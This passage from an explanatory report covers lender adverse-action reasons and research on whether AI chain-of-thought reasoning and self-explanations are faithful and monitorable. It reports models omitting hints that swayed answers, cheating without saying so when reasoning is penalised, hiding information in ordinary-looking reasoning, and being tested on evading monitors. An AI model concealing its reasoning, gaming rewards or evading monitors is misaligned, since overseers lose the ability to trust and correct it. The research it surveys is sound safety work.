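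The CFPB has withdrawn both circulars. Its online list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, dates the withdrawal of the 2022 circular to 12 May 2025, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the 2023 circular among the 67. The withdrawal did not repeal the Act or Regulation B, so lenders have the same duty to give reasons as before, but the regulator no longer tells them how that duty applies to complex models. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025) explains that the bureau regards guidance as generally non-binding and as creating no substantive rights. It also reports that the bureau is reducing its enforcement work, so an inaccurate notice is probably less likely to have consequences.

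The law requires specific reasons but does not require a program to compose them, so a canned phrase is acceptable if it is true. That is more lenient than Moore and Paris's fidelity requirement, and it seems sensible, because the hard part is choosing the phrase and the wording is rarely a problem. If the lender adds up points for income, debts and payment history, a short program can find where the applicant lost the most. With an opaque model, the choice depends on a second process that estimates how much each input mattered, which the lender would have to test much as Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps.

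### Whether written reasoning drives the answer

Language models can explain themselves in fluent English. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Developers train some of them, called reasoning models, to write out long working before they answer. This text, known as a chain of thought, looks like MYCIN's trace, but it is output from the same weights that produce the answer, not a separate record of the program's steps. Nothing in the design ensures that the answer depends on it.

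The most direct way to test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer is to edit the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a study of how faithful such reasoning is, reports that Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied substantially from task to task, so the same model's answers can depend on its written reasoning for some questions but not others.

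Another test adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including a remark that an authority favours one option and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model changes its answer to match a hint, the hint presumably influenced the answer, and a faithful account should mention the hint. Young repeated the design in 2026 with 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each kind, giving 41,832 answers. Hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases.

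| Model and study | Influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Chen and colleagues, as Young reports) | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Chen and colleagues, as Young reports) | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of 12 (Young) | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of 12 (Young) | 89.9% |

Rates vary widely among Young's models, and he found that a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Low rates are evidently not inevitable. But small differences between the rates mean little, because each rate depends on who or what decides whether a passage acknowledges the hint. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

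It also matters which text a person reads. Young counted keywords and found that the models acknowledged the hints in about 87.5 per cent of their working but only about 28.6 per cent of their final answers. He concludes that the models systematically suppress this acknowledgement. That may be too strong, since keywords are a crude measure and a final answer is usually much shorter than the working and omits many other things too. Still, a user who sees only the final answer usually gets an explanation that omits the hint.

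These experiments use planted hints, so they might exaggerate the problem in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One sign was a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions, such as "yes" to both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", with a different argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and the pattern suggests that the model was inclined towards "yes" before it wrote either one. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

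One way around the difficulty is to give the reasoning to a conventional program. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates the question into code, such as Python, and the computer then runs the code. Because the code produces the answer, as RULE009 produced MYCIN's, Swartout's argument applies again. The argument doesn't cover the translation, though, and if the model misreads the question, the code will answer a different one. The method also doesn't suit open-ended questions that nobody can express as code.

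### Whether self-explanations help predict behaviour

People can learn a good deal about a model from an explanation that omits something that influenced it. For this reason, Mayne, Kang and colleagues measured how useful self-explanations are for prediction in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They also expected tests based on catching errors to become less informative as models improved and made fewer errors.

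Researchers gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, short descriptions from seven datasets. A typical question was whether a patient with certain symptoms had heart disease. The model answered and explained its answer. A second model then tried to guess how the first would answer about a similar patient who differed in one or two respects, such as age. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. If age had determined the first model's answer, a good explanation would include that fact, and the second guess would be more accurate.

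The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

```
gain = (accuracy with explanation - accuracy without)
       / (1 - accuracy without)
```

If the predictor is right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, its error rate falls by 9 points out of 30, a gain of 30 per cent. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the 18 models' gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so even the best model's explanations left about two-thirds of the predictor's mistakes uncorrected.

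Mayne and colleagues compared a model's explanation of its own answer with explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The predictor did better with the original model's explanation, even when the other model was stronger. If the explanations were only plausible arguments for the answer, like those a reconstructive explainer produces, they would presumably have been just as good from either source. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some access to their own workings that an outside observer lacks.

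Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. That principle clearly implies the same choice if the men and women are swapped, but when Mayne and colleagues swapped them, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

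Predicting a program's output is also a looser standard for an explanation than matching the steps the program follows. Rudin's imaginary model that cites race could predict arrest scores fairly well without describing how the original calculates them. Mayne and colleagues reduce this risk by changing only one or two details at a time, which can separate factors that usually go together. But their pairs come from real data, so some combinations that would expose a false reason may never occur. Their results cover yes-or-no judgements about short profiles and may not hold for an AI system that works on a piece of software for hours.

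The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical. It says self-explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection, and it doubts that existing tests can settle whether they are faithful. A model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice, so a single run is weak evidence. Asking for an explanation can also make the model's answers worse, and then the tester is no longer studying the behaviour that needed explaining. Mayne and colleagues varied whether the answer or the explanation came first, but they collected only one output per question from each model.

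If models have some access to their own workings, developers could train them to use it. They might measure how much a network's answer depends on each part of a question, ask the network to describe this, and reward it when the description matches the measurement. This would tie the explanation to the weights, which is closer to what Swartout wanted than an explanation learned from human writing. The descriptions would still come from learned weights, so developers would have to keep testing them on kinds of questions the training had not covered.

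### Hard tasks and rewards for the text

Written reasoning may matter more on difficult problems because a standard language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. If a problem needs more sequential steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them. Suppose it has to apply 20 adjustments to a dose in order, each depending on the last. The figure it writes after the tenth adjustment is then part of the computation, and changing it would change the final dose. On such tasks the text is close to being what drives the model's behaviour. A model may not need any working to pick an option in a multiple-choice question, so the hint experiments could make readers too pessimistic about harder tasks.

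Text that carries the computation might still not mean what it appears to mean. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt in which language models learned to hide information in reasoning that looked ordinary. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company looked for such hidden reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, its most capable publicly released model, and found no evidence of it. OpenAI infers that the risk of a model evading monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This supports the argument about hard tasks, but only indirectly.

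Training can also weaken the link between text and behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader also takes off points when the model's reasoning says it is going to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without saying so, and the second may be easier to learn. Rewarding text for looking good therefore has different effects from rewarding it for agreeing with an independent measurement.

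Leaving a model's reasoning ungraded doesn't guarantee that it is faithful either. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning that led models to exploit hints, the models mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time. He attributes this to rewards based only on outcomes, which gave the models no reason to mention the hints.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning. One is that automated graders should not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers have found this guideline hard to follow. OpenAI had already discovered that graders accidentally had access to the reasoning during the training of several released models. It found no clear loss of monitorability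 (how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions), but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. An outside review, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

Anthropic made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that the company reported exposing about 8 per cent of the reasoning to the reward calculation while training Claude Mythos. The same error affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time.

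Monitorability can fall from one model to the next. OpenAI reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. A less revealing chain of thought is weaker evidence of how a model behaves, but it doesn't mean the model behaves worse, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company measures monitorability during training and before release.

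The argument about hard tasks also depends on how developers build their models. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which can run the same layers repeatedly before writing the next token. More looping would let a model do more of its calculation without writing anything down. The safety experts Fortune interviewed feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's steps, though they were not necessarily worried about Astra's own reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping written reasoning open to monitoring.
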